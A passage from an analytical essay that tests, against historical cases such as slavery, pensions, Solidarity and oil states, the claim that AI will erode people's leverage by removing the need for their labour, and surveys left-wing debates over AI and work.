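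States have a better incentive because they cannot easily replace their populations. During the Boer War, the British army found many volunteers unfit to serve, and an official committee reported on the nation's physical condition in 1904. Parliament allowed local authorities to provide school meals in 1906 and required medical inspections of schoolchildren in 1907. Hungry children had no bargaining power, so this is good evidence for implicit alignment. But the school meals bill came from William Wilson, who belonged to the first sizable group of Labour members, and organized workers had just helped elect them. The government's need for fit recruits made it receptive to a proposal the labor movement was already making.

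The largest change in the newer argument is that it no longer requires anyone to organize. This implies that people will be treated tolerably as long as institutions depend on them, even if they have no other power. A Marxist would expect people in that position to be treated badly.

Removing the opponent is also a real change. In the bargaining example, the firm gains whatever its workers lose, but institutions could gradually stop serving people in general without anyone planning to benefit. (Whether the owners of AI would lose too is a separate dispute.) The difference in the final row of the table is one of degree. Past machines took over particular tasks, and somebody still needed the people they displaced. Amodei describes AI as "a general labor substitute for humans", which would be good at the new jobs as well as the old ones.

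The shared premise can be tested on groups that were useful but treated badly, or treated well without being useful. The result depends largely on what counts as good treatment, because a government can provide for people generously and still give them no say in its decisions.

### Enslaved workers and the American Civil War

In 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States, and the cotton they grew made up more than half of the country's exports. The economy clearly depended on their labor. Each enslaved person was an expensive asset, so owners had a reason to keep them alive and able to work, but only while that cost less than replacing them. During the Atlantic slave trade, many Caribbean sugar planters found it cheaper to work people to death and buy others. The coffee company with ten applicants for every job would likewise have little reason to protect any one worker.

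Depending on workers also gave owners a reason to use force. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that where land is plentiful and labor scarce, landowners need laws that stop workers from leaving, since free workers would either demand high wages or farm for themselves. On this view, labor scarcity would help free workers, but when landowners control the state it can lead to slavery or serfdom, so that being needed makes workers worse off.

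In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), W. E. B. Du Bois described how this dependence finally gave enslaved people power. He argued that they carried out a general strike during the Civil War. At first they waited to see what the two armies would do. In May 1861, three men whom the Confederates had put to work on fortifications escaped to Fort Monroe, a Union post in Virginia, and the commander, Benjamin Butler, refused to return them. More people left the plantations as Union troops advanced, and Du Bois estimated that perhaps half a million eventually took part in the strike. They deprived the Confederacy of labor it needed to feed and supply its armies, and many went to work for the Union. About 200,000 Black men served in the Union army and navy. Abraham Lincoln wrote in a draft letter of August 1864 that the Union could not keep up the war if it lost its Black soldiers, sailors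 and laborers to the enemy.

Historians have questioned the word "strike" because no committee called one and there was no common list of demands. Du Bois meant that people were rejecting the conditions of their work, not merely stopping work. His interpretation can withstand the objection about organization, but it depends on the presence of the Union army. Planters had needed enslaved labor just as much in 1859. By 1863, enslaved people had gained an alternative, in the terms of the bargaining example, because they could go to the Union army, a second powerful institution that wanted them.

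Planters still needed labor after the war, so Southern legislatures passed laws that punished Black people who left their employers or had no contract. Congress and federal troops held back this system for some years. When that protection ended, white Southerners took away most of the political rights that Black Southerners had won, even though the cotton economy still depended on their work.

### Pensioners

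Retired people are close to the opposite case. Most employers do not need them and armies do not want them, yet rich countries spend an average of around 8 percent of national income on public pensions.

Pensioners' votes can't be the whole explanation. Older people do vote more in American presidential elections, where about three quarters of citizens over 65 turn out, compared with about half of those under 25. But *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2004) compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies did not spend noticeably more on pensions than other governments, after allowing for differences such as income and the age of the population.

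Past contributions also matter. Franklin Roosevelt said that he had built payroll contributions into Social Security to give contributors "a legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions. The political right has held up much better than the legal one. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that workers acquire no property right in future benefits, so Congress may change them.

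Pensioners have also won concessions through street protests without help from strikers, which none of Silver's successful movements did. In January 2005 the Russian government replaced free public transport, medicines and other benefits with cash payments that many recipients thought too small. Pensioners blocked roads in several cities. The government brought forward a pension increase, and many regions restored cheap travel. The protesters could not have stopped the economy by refusing to work, but the government was embarrassed and unwilling to treat elderly people as harshly as it might have treated other demonstrators.

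So people do not have to be useful now to be provided for, but their usefulness may still matter. A pension is partly deferred pay, which workers accept in place of higher wages. Cutting pensions angers many people whose work is still needed, because they have parents to support and expect to retire themselves. If AI displaced today's workers, they could make the same claim as pensioners, because they have already contributed. Their grandchildren might never have held a job and would then have to base their claim on citizenship alone.

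### Poland in 1980

Soviet-type states are a good test of whether private ownership is essential to the left's argument. In communist Poland, the state owned nearly all industry and claimed to rule on behalf of the working class, but it still needed workers to come to work.

In December 1970, shipyard workers on Poland's Baltic coast marched against higher food prices, and soldiers and police killed more than 40 people. When prices rose again in the summer of 1980, workers mostly stayed inside their workplaces. On August 14, workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk went on strike to demand that management reinstate Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator fired a few months before she was due to retire. Other workplaces joined, and a committee representing several hundred of them put forward 21 demands. On August 31 the government signed an agreement allowing independent trade unions, which no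 Soviet-bloc state had done before. The new union, Solidarity, soon had about 10 million members in a country of some 36 million.

The change of tactics fits Silver's distinction closely. Marchers could only disturb the peace, and the army could shoot them, whereas strikers who occupied a shipyard were among equipment the state needed and would have been hard to replace. The case also supports the wider version of the argument, because the institution that gave way was both employer and government and had no shareholders.

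Whether this counts against the left depends on how one defines class. Two Polish Marxists, Jacek Kuroń and Karol Modzelewski, argued in a 1965 open letter that the party bureaucracy was a ruling class because it collectively controlled production and decided what to do with the surplus. The government imprisoned them for the letter, and both later helped lead Solidarity. On their theory, Poland was an ordinary case of class conflict under an unusual form of ownership. The newer argument can then still be read as an extension of the older one, but only if class is defined by control instead of legal ownership. An AI system that controlled production might also meet that definition.

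The state took back its concession after 16 months. On December 13, 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law and deployed roughly 100,000 soldiers and police. They arrested the union's leaders and broke the strikes that followed, killing nine miners at the Wujek coal mine. Poland needed its workers as much as it had in 1980, and they had shown that they could organize, but for a time force was enough to suppress them. New strikes in 1988 helped bring the government back to negotiations, and partly free elections followed in June 1989. By then the Soviet Union was also no longer willing to prop up its allies, so workers' leverage explains only part of the outcome.

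Kulveit and colleagues' point about security forces applies to Jaruzelski, who could overcome workers' refusal only because tens of thousands of soldiers and police obeyed him. If machines could do their job, a future government could impose martial law without relying on anyone's obedience.

### Oil and democracy

Oil states are the closest thing to a statistical test. A government funded by oil needs less tax and less work from its citizens, so it should have less reason to give them a say in how it governs. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) bases its account of AI on this comparison.

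Early claims about oil and authoritarianism came mostly from studies of single countries in the Middle East, where almost every government was authoritarian anyway. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, a total of 2,183 country-year observations. He scored each political system from 0 to 10 (most democratic) and tested whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of its GDP, predicted its score five years later. His model controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the country's earlier score and the year.

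They did. A country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in the mid-1990s would lose about 1.5 points because of oil alone. The same reliance on other minerals would lower its score by 2.1 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. Ross notes that farming employs many more people for the same value of exports and brings the state less income, so a theory of dependence would predict this result.

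Oil's antidemocratic effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that starts to export $10 billion of oil a year. If its income per head was $800 beforehand, its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points within five years, but if its income per head was $8,000, the score would fall by only 0.16. Large oil discoveries had no visible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

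Ross was less successful at finding out why oil had this effect. If the reason is that untaxed citizens make fewer demands, adding a measure of taxation to the model should account for much of the effect. Adding it reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent, and the effect of taxes on democracy disappeared when he allowed two or three years for taxes to act. Government spending accounted for 7 percent and military spending for 6 percent. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but rarely to demands that governments account for the money. This is fairly weak support for the idea that governments grant representation because they need taxes.

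Ross also mentioned in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Oil-rich countries might instead be less democratic for some older reason, such as a weak state or the way their borders were drawn.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) built their challenge on this point in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They collected data going back to 1800 and looked for changes within each country as its resource income rose and fell. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they graphed, only 8 showed a pattern consistent with a resource curse. In 19, more resource income went with more democracy, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no general harm to democracy in statistical models covering up to 163 countries.

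Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and agreed with Haber and Menaldo about most of the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and from 1940 to 1980 dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often under a stricter definition of an oil producer. Andersen and Ross object that Haber and Menaldo compared oil producers mainly with their own past. Many oil states did become slightly more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries changed far more, as one would expect if oil hindered democratization.

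Their explanation is that governments did not receive most of the oil money until the 1970s. Until then, a handful of Western companies controlled production, shipping and sales. Producing countries then nationalized their oil or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate the government share of profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974. Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove this was the cause. They chose 1980 as the dividing line after the events, but any year from 1982 to 1990 gives a clearer result, so their finding does not depend on choosing 1980.

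The effect is modest, however. An increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the dividing line is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that even among the authoritarian oil producers of recent decades, oil explains only about 4.5 percent of the variation in democracy within countries.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link that was too large to dismiss but varied considerably by region and political institutions. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy and freedom. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found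 signs of an oil curse when they did not control for older institutions that favor democracy. This suggests that differences in those institutions explain some of what others have blamed on oil.

Brooks and Kurtz's *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* reviews several studies suggesting that resource income stabilizes whatever kind of government a country already has, possibly including democracies. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* cites research in which oil wealth made democracies more stable or more democratic, though other studies found no such benefit. Timor-Leste depends heavily on oil and is a functioning democracy. Companies have recently found huge reserves in Guyana, but Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* concludes that oil has not fundamentally transformed politics there in the way the resource curse theory predicts.

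The best-supported claim is that oil income has helped existing dictatorships survive since about 1980. There is much less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships, which is what people in today's democracies would need to know. Defenders of the comparison can reply that Norway never became independent of its citizens, because fuel exports were about 13 percent of its GDP in the mid-1990s and its government still needed nurses, engineers and taxpayers. That reply is reasonable, but it means that democratic oil states provide no direct evidence of what happens when a democracy stops needing its people.

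Oil apparently began to protect dictators when their governments took it over from foreign companies, which also supports the left's interest in ownership. Block's argument implies that a government that left AI in private hands would still depend on investors. A government that owned the systems would be closer to a rentier state. Public ownership without democratic control freed many oil governments from depending on their citizens, so a socialist who relies on this evidence has to explain who would control the state that owned the AI.

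In the smaller Gulf monarchies, the people whose labor the economy needs most tend to be treated worse than those whose labor it needs least. Close to nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who do nearly all the private-sector work. Employers depend completely on these workers as a group but can replace individuals from abroad, and a worker who causes trouble can be deported. Citizens, whose labor the economy could mostly do without, receive public jobs, free health care and help with housing but have very little say in government, which makes them a real example of relative disempowerment.

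Their comfort also depends on the ruler's goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that becomes the main distributor of income gains economic leverage over the people who receive it. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament, the most assertive in the Gulf, in May 2024. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of the citizenship that such benefits require.

### Coal miners and oil workers

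In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), Timothy Mitchell explains the politics of oil by looking at the work of getting fuel out of the ground and moving it, whereas economists usually focus on the money oil brings in. From the 1880s, industrial countries ran on coal that large numbers of miners dug by hand, underground and mostly out of sight of their supervisors. Trains carried it along a few main lines to factories, ports and power stations. Miners, railway workers and dockers could each cut off the supply, and together they could stop an economy. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries generally. Mitchell argues that this power to interrupt energy supplies helped workers win the vote, the right to form unions and the first welfare programs.

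Oil needs fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace much of the labor of hauling. Tankers can change course, so a strike in one port or oil field is easier to get around. Mitchell argues that American planners encouraged Western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the coal miners. More than a tenth of Marshall Plan aid paid for oil. Europe was also short of coal, and oil was convenient, so some of the switch would probably have happened without any political motive.

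British miners show the effect of this change in one industry. Their strikes in 1972 and 1974 caused power cuts, and during the 1974 dispute Edward Heath's government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week, called an election and lost office. Before the strike of 1984–85, Margaret Thatcher's government built up large stocks of coal at the power stations, and during the strike the stations burned far more oil. The miners stayed out for a year and lost. Many in Nottinghamshire kept working, so the strikers were also less united than before. But they had much less bargaining power because the country could generate enough electricity without them, even though much of it still came from coal.

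Oil workers can be powerful too. In the autumn of 1978, strikes in Iran's oil industry cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million within weeks. The shah had spent much of the country's oil money on the military, which could shoot demonstrators but not run the oil fields. He left the country in January 1979. A few tens of thousands of workers had great leverage because the state depended so heavily on one industry, and their strike gave millions of demonstrators power they lacked on their own.

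This qualifies the comparison between AI and oil. A state that lived on AI revenue might stop depending on most citizens but still depend heavily on the technicians who kept its data centers running. Those technicians could use the power this gave them on behalf of everyone else, as the Iranian oil workers did, or only for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if AI eventually replaces the technicians too.

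### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Employers and states needed enslaved Americans, and Gulf employers need migrant workers today, but neither the enslaved nor the migrants have received much in return. Being needed is not strictly necessary for good treatment either, since pensioners and Gulf citizens receive a good deal without being of much economic use.

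A weaker claim still holds, namely that dependence makes concessions more likely when people can refuse together and when those who depend on them cannot easily replace or coerce them. Enslaved Americans could refuse in large numbers once the Union army was close. Polish workers won an independent union by occupying their workplaces, and lost it when the army proved willing to act against them. British miners lost much of their leverage when power stations could run without them for a year. In each case the need for people's work mattered, but what they gained depended on the other conditions.

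The amended claim generalizes the left's argument because it does not require private ownership, so it applies to armies, communist governments and oil-rich monarchies as well as capitalists. It does not support the idea that institutions automatically look after people as long as they depend on those people. That idea is most accurate for bare survival, but in the Caribbean it failed even for that. Kulveit and colleagues could drop it and keep most of their conclusion, because AI would also weaken people's ability to strike, desert or disobey. But they would then be describing the loss of a power that has always been very unequally shared.

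The pensioners and the Gulf citizens are the best reason for hope, since they show that people can live well without being needed. But they live in societies where other people still do the necessary work, including enforcing their claims. Judges, officials and police officers enforce pension laws, and most of them expect to draw a pension themselves.

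## The split on the left over whether AI replaces workers

The left disagrees about whether AI will ever do the work that societies now need people for. Some socialists think AI companies may succeed in replacing human labor, and treat this as a problem of capitalism. Others expect employers to use AI mainly to watch workers, simplify their jobs and pay them less. Both camps distrust the same companies and support many of the same laws. But only the first shares the worry of Kulveit and colleagues, since workers whose jobs have merely got worse can still go on strike.

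### Full replacement as a problem of capitalism

The American journalist Garrison Lovely argues for the first view at length in his book *Obsolete* (2026). In *“Sam Altman Would Hate It”*, his announcement of the book, Lovely complains that the term "artificial general intelligence" makes people ask whether a machine might think instead of what it might do. He prefers to call it a new type of machine that "produces labor itself".

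A loom replaces some labor, but a mill owner who keeps expanding eventually needs more workers, who take many years to raise and train. If AI could do any job, the owner could buy more labor as easily as more looms. Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), calls this an attempt "to turn capital into labor". (Jacobin's website names Lovely as the reviewer, which must be a mistake, because the review discusses him in the third person.) In the bargaining example, *f*, the share of output a firm can produce without its workers, would approach 1 at every firm at once, so no worker could escape by changing employers.

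Lovely combines the language of the two traditions. He writes that a tiny group of people is trying to make humanity obsolete, but he expects the winners to be AI developers, owners of capital, bosses and rich countries. He calls the project "an inequality engine". According to the review, he also blames competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability both for the harm chatbots do now and for the catastrophes that AI safety researchers fear. This is close to the extension reading, although Lovely takes the dangers of uncontrolled AI more seriously than most socialists do.

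Lovely also thinks the two camps on the left are describing one project. *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), an extract from the book published in Jacobin, goes back to Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in nineteenth-century England. Babbage wanted employers to watch workers closely and divide their work into standard, measurable tasks, as a step toward automating it altogether. Lovely takes this history from the AI scholar Meredith Whittaker, who traces Babbage's ideas about controlling workers back to slave plantations. Amazon does both today, tracking its warehouse packers minute by minute while trying to replace them with robots.

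When managers break a job into small, measured tasks, it becomes easier to hand to a machine, so this plausibly leads to automation, though not always. Clothing manufacturers simplified sewing long ago, but people still do most of it because their wages are low.

Lovely's evidence that AI will replace workers mostly shows that employers want it to. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told him that the chief executives he meets will automate jobs "as fast as they possibly can". In a World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,000 large employers, over 40 percent planned to cut staff by 2030 because of automation. Lovely also points out that the most valuable companies of recent decades were worth between $3.5 million and $30 million per employee, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are worth $140 million or more. But these valuations reflect investors' hopes, and an overpriced company with a small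 staff would have an equally high ratio without having replaced anyone.

Butterick is interested in what happens politically if AI does what its sellers promise, more than in whether it can do every job. He compares AI to a tomato-picking machine that the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote about in 1980. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine in the 1950s, and it worked very well, but only large growers could afford it. Without any malfunction or misuse, it helped reduce the number of tomato growers in California from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

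Butterick grants the AI companies' claim that people will be materially better off, then asks who will hand out the "goodies". He expects the companies to do it themselves, like the owners of nineteenth-century company towns, because they would resist the taxes a government would need to do it. The Constitution's protection of free speech prevents the United States government from cutting off someone's unemployment benefits for criticizing it, but a private company could withdraw its goodies from its critics. Past labor movements succeeded, he argues, because workers and industry were "adversarial yet remained interdependent". People who had lost their jobs to AI companies would rely on them for food and health care, but the companies would not need their work.

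The prediction about company towns is the weakest part of this argument. Governments already run large pension and health systems, and they would probably tax or take over AI companies before letting them feed the country. But Butterick's point about dependence would also apply to government benefits if voters had no other leverage. Kuwait's rulers, for example, took away people's citizenship without any company's help.

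He also argues that AI continues an older trend. Between 1948 and 1973, American productivity rose by 96.7 percent and wages by 91.3 percent. Between 1973 and 2013, productivity rose by 74.4 percent, but ordinary workers' wages rose by only 9.2 percent. These figures support his claim that the trend is older, because workers' pay was clearly falling behind productivity long before chatbots. For the same reason, a fall in workers' share of income today is not enough to show that AI caused it.

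Jacobin's *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat*, from July 2025, connects the two literatures. It lists *Gradual Disempowerment* among the forecasts that had begun to circulate beyond computer scientists, and asks the left to start working out egalitarian policies. It also warns that AI companies need customers to believe their products can replace labor. This gives the companies a reason to exaggerate what their products can do, though their claims may still be true.

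### AI as a way to discipline and cheapen workers

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna predict that AI will make people's jobs "a lot shittier" rather than take them over. Hanna told the Truthout podcast host Hayes (2026), in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, that employers use AI as "a cudgel against the working class". Hayes accepts that some people have lost work to AI but says that employers far more often use it to "surveil, control, and devalue" workers. Jacobin's *The Problem With AI Is About Power, Not Technology* (2024) had already argued that AI was degrading human labor rather than abolishing it, and that machinery has usually done the same since the Industrial Revolution.

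In *AI demands a class struggle response*, Ivan Drury Zarin, a Canadian bus driver and college teacher, applies Braverman's account of deskilling to new cameras that a contractor called Transdev installed on its buses. The old cameras saved a 20-second clip when a bus hit a bump, and a union member in the local office decided which clips managers should see. The new ones record constantly and sound an alarm if a driver looks at the map for too long. They sometimes mistake a line of tar for a road marking. An outside company with non-union staff now decides what to report, by rules the union has never seen.

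Transdev also replaced the drivers' quarterly training classes with videos that each driver watches alone on a parked bus. The videos save thousands of paid hours, but they end the drivers' only regular chance to sit in a room together and complain, which Drury Zarin had found the most useful part of the training. Almost none of this would appear in a study that only counted jobs. In Erik Olin Wright's terms, the drivers have lost some associational power but kept their structural power, because the buses still won't run without them.

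Drury Zarin also cites Braverman on how workers get used to degraded work. When Henry Ford introduced the assembly line, so many men quit that by the end of 1913 the company had to hire 963 people to add 100 to its workforce. Once other carmakers copied the system, workers had nowhere better to go. But in January 1914 Ford had also raised pay to as much as $5 a day, roughly double the usual rate. Workers whose jobs had become miserable could still force a large concession, because Ford needed them to run the line.

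The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow is harder to place. His book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026) uses "centaur" for a person assisted by a machine and "reverse centaur" for a person who has to assist one, such as a warehouse worker who keeps pace with an algorithm. *Who serves whom?*, a review by the Institute of Current World Affairs, stresses that he cares more about who has power over whom than about the device. This is Braverman's argument too. But Doctorow also says that bosses are firing productive workers en masse and replacing them with AI that can't do their jobs. He therefore expects replacement, at least for a time, with bad results. Jacobin's interview *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) mentions advertisements in San Francisco that tell employers to "STOP HIRING HUMANS".

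Others argue that AI can weaken workers even if it doesn't work. The AI Skeptics Reading Group's newsletter paraphrases Hagen Blix, coauthor of *Why We Fear AI*, as saying that companies can use the threat of AI to bully people into accepting lower wages. Working Library's piece, also titled *Why We Fear AI*, quotes Blix and his coauthor, Ingeborg Glimmer, who think "productivity" is often a polite word for supervision and lower pay. Overland, an Australian literary magazine, describes AI systems as "a standing reserve army of would-be scabs".

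The worked bargaining example supports this up to a point, since a credible threat lowers pay by itself. But the threat loses force once workers learn that it is empty. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. Agents who knew this could bargain harder than before. AI that does half a job well is therefore much more dangerous to workers than AI that does none of it, so the technology's real abilities matter to this camp too.

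Pompougnac (2026), in *AI and the Class Struggle*, doubts mass automation because, he argues, labor reforms and pressure from employers keep making workers cheaper, until they cost less than the machines that might replace them. The textile industry, for example, moved to countries such as Bangladesh and kept its factories barely automated. This is a good explanation of why employers don't adopt expensive machines, but a subscription to an AI model costs far less than robots for a sewing factory. An accountant's wage can't fall to the cost of the electricity that runs a model, because the accountant couldn't live on it.

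How much AI would weaken unions depends on which jobs it can do. The labor journalist Hamilton Nolan worries that AI will shrink the part of the economy where unions can help until it is "too small to matter to most humans". Fong (2026) replies in *Let's Not Confuse Labor's Problems with White-Collar AI Doomerism* that if AI eliminated 30 percent of professional and related jobs, unions would lose 1.65 million members, and the unionized share of the workforce would fall from 10 to 8.9 percent. These occupations employ 25.7 percent of American wage and salary earners, and 14.7 percent of their workers are union members.

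Fong assumes, without saying so, that everyone who loses a job finds another one without a union. If they all left the workforce instead, the unionized share would be about 9.6 percent, which is higher than his figure even though the workers would be worse off. He is right that American unions have bigger problems than AI, since their share of the workforce halved between 1983 and the arrival of ChatGPT. But a 30 percent cut in one group of occupations is far smaller than what Lovely and Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, so Fong's answer hardly addresses their argument.

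### Can owners profit without workers?

Some Marxists make a more basic objection, that full automation would destroy profit. For Marx, only human labor creates new value. Machines only pass their own cost on to their products, while workers add more value than they receive in wages. This surplus value is the source of all profit.

Suppose firms together spend 80 on machines and materials and 20 on wages, and their workers add 40 in new value. The owners keep 20, a return of 20 percent on the 100 they spent. If firms automate until they spend 95 on machines and materials and 5 on wages, and workers still add twice what they earn, the owners keep 5, and with no workers they keep nothing. Each firm automates anyway, because the first one to do so can undercut the others.

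Peter Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of robots to defend this conclusion. If a robot produces goods worth more than it cost, other firms in a competitive market will buy the same robot and produce more of the same goods, until the price falls so far that sales only just cover the robot's cost. A firm can keep its price high for longer if no other firm has such a robot. If a chair costs $10 to make by hand and $2 with the robot, the firm can charge almost $10. But Ross thinks the extra profit of almost $8 comes out of its competitors' profits, so owners as a whole gain nothing.

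He then imagines a robot that can reproduce itself. It works ten hours a day, four on maintaining and reproducing itself and six on making a widget. Since the robot costs nothing to replace, competition would drive the widget's price to zero. Its owner would have plenty of widgets but could make no profit from selling them. He thinks the same is true of slaves, who on his reading of Marx produce no surplus value, although cotton planters grew rich on slave labor.

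Other Marxists disagree about why labor should be special. Ian Wright points out that economists could measure surplus oil or surplus corn in the same way as surplus labor. He argues that labor differs because people can invent and adapt while machines can't, and he accepts that sufficiently advanced AI would create value too. Peter Ross, replying to Wright, objects that Marx was explaining wage labor and markets, not human creativity. A third participant, Gil Schaeffer, calls value theory "fatally flawed" and thinks the important question is who controls production. The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio challenged the falling rate of profit with a well-known mathematical result in 1961, showing that the general rate of profit can't fall if firms adopt only machines that lower their costs and real wages don't rise.

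The problem is easier to see if the robots make more robots instead of widgets. An owner might start the year with 100 robots and end it with 120. Competition can make widgets worthless, but here robots are both the input and the output, so a fall in their price affects both equally. The owner is 20 percent richer although nobody has worked. The robots would also need land and energy, and whoever owned those could charge for them.

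Peter Ross would call the extra 20 robots a surplus product, not surplus value. The distinction is fair, and an economy like this might no longer be capitalism as Marx defined it. But that would do very little to help people without robots. If owners can get what they want directly from machines, they don't need profit, customers or workers. Value theory may imply that capitalism can't survive full automation, but it doesn't follow that workers would control what replaces it. Schaeffer's version of the left's argument is about control, so automation weakens it much less.

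### Kagan-Kans's criticism and the replies

Early in 2026 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans accused the left of refusing to think seriously about AI. His article in the newsletter Transformer, *The left is missing out on AI*, quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 describing chatbots as programs that merely predict or rearrange words. Doctorow had called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans traces this view to Bender, whose 2021 paper with three coauthors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they combine words by probability without knowing what the words refer to.

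Kagan-Kans replies that a system trained to predict words across a huge range of text may have to build some representation of the world. Newer models also learn from which answers people prefer and work through problems in steps. He finds Bender's position hard to test because she says that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning "in principle", so no improvement in what models do could count against her. He compares the word "just" in "AI just predicts the next word" to the old argument that carbon dioxide can't matter because it makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. In both cases, someone describes something correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about its effects.

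He also thinks the left contradicts itself about jobs, since it believes both that AI isn't real and can't do the work, and that bosses want to replace workers with it. This is less of a contradiction than he suggests, because a manager can replace competent workers with AI and get worse results, as Klarna found. The position becomes hard to defend only when AI gets good at the job.

Lovely had made much the same complaint as Kagan-Kans two years earlier in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, where he noted that friends on the left like to call capitalism the real misaligned superintelligence and said he did not find this reassuring. Kagan-Kans allows for exceptions, among them Bernie Sanders and the British writer Aaron Bastani, who hoped in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) that automation could free people from toil.

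Gita Jackson answered angrily within days. Jackson's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, published by Aftermath, says that leftists like high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines, and that they ask of AI, "does this improve my life?" Jackson also defends the autocomplete view, arguing that simple arithmetic is still simple when done billions of times and that chatbots often miscount the letters in "strawberry". A person can reasonably reject a useful technology because somebody else will get the benefits. The autocomplete argument is weaker, because AI models had solved much harder problems than counting letters by then, and they have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

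Brian Merchant, who has written a sympathetic history of the Luddites, replied differently in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, local campaigns that have stopped data centers, and the popularity of the writers and actors who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. These are real successes, but they answer only part of Kagan-Kans's criticism, the charge that the left has no influence. Merchant made clear on a podcast with Jon Bateman, *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), that he doesn't deny that AI is useful or that it can write code. He thinks the important fact about AI is how bosses use it to deskill and destabilize workers.

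Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mostly sides with Kagan-Kans, although her organization, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California. She says of whether AI is about to become as capable as people that "it doesn't really matter. At least not politically", because AI is already changing society. She is right about laws on workplace surveillance, but the question matters a great deal for long-term strategy. A movement that expects workers to remain necessary will invest in strikes, while one that doesn't will want to secure its gains before strikes stop working.

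The writer Freddie deBoer has argued that when a really big change comes, nobody will have to shout about it. The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* agrees but adds that the change might come suddenly rather than gradually. This matters especially for leverage, because people who wait until nobody needs their labor will have lost their best means of objecting.

By the autumn of 2026 the left was arguing in its own magazines about how seriously to take warnings about AI. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, criticized those who dismiss such warnings as "criti-hype", criticism that flatters an industry by exaggerating its power. The British socialist Richard Seymour had just called the risk "100 percent bullshit". Phillips answered that a danger can be real even when some warnings about it are false, and that many of those giving them have no financial interest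 in AI. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), from the same month, replied in effect that exaggeration does harm of its own, because it has encouraged armies and hospitals to trust systems that aren't ready. In November, Lee (2026), in *Socialists and AI*, still claimed that AI "can only spit out what it has been fed". Kagan-Kans's criticism is a fair description of Lee and Seymour, but no longer of the left as a whole.

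Much of this disagreement is about whether AI understands anything, which has little bearing on whether it replaces workers. An employer who buys a translation or a piece of software is paying for the result. If AI can produce a good enough result cheaply enough, translators lose their bargaining power even if it doesn't understand the text.

### The labor-market evidence

The best-known study of AI and jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then followed employment in each age group from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. By July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 6 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software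 development and customer service, while employment of older workers in those occupations had risen by 6 to 9 percent.

A firm might hire fewer young programmers because it is having a bad year, so the economists compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firms. On this measure, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. A revision in November 2025 put the figure at 16 percent. The fall took place over nearly three years, not "just over a year" as Jacobin's caption to Lovely's extract states. The figure measures a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in six lost a job.

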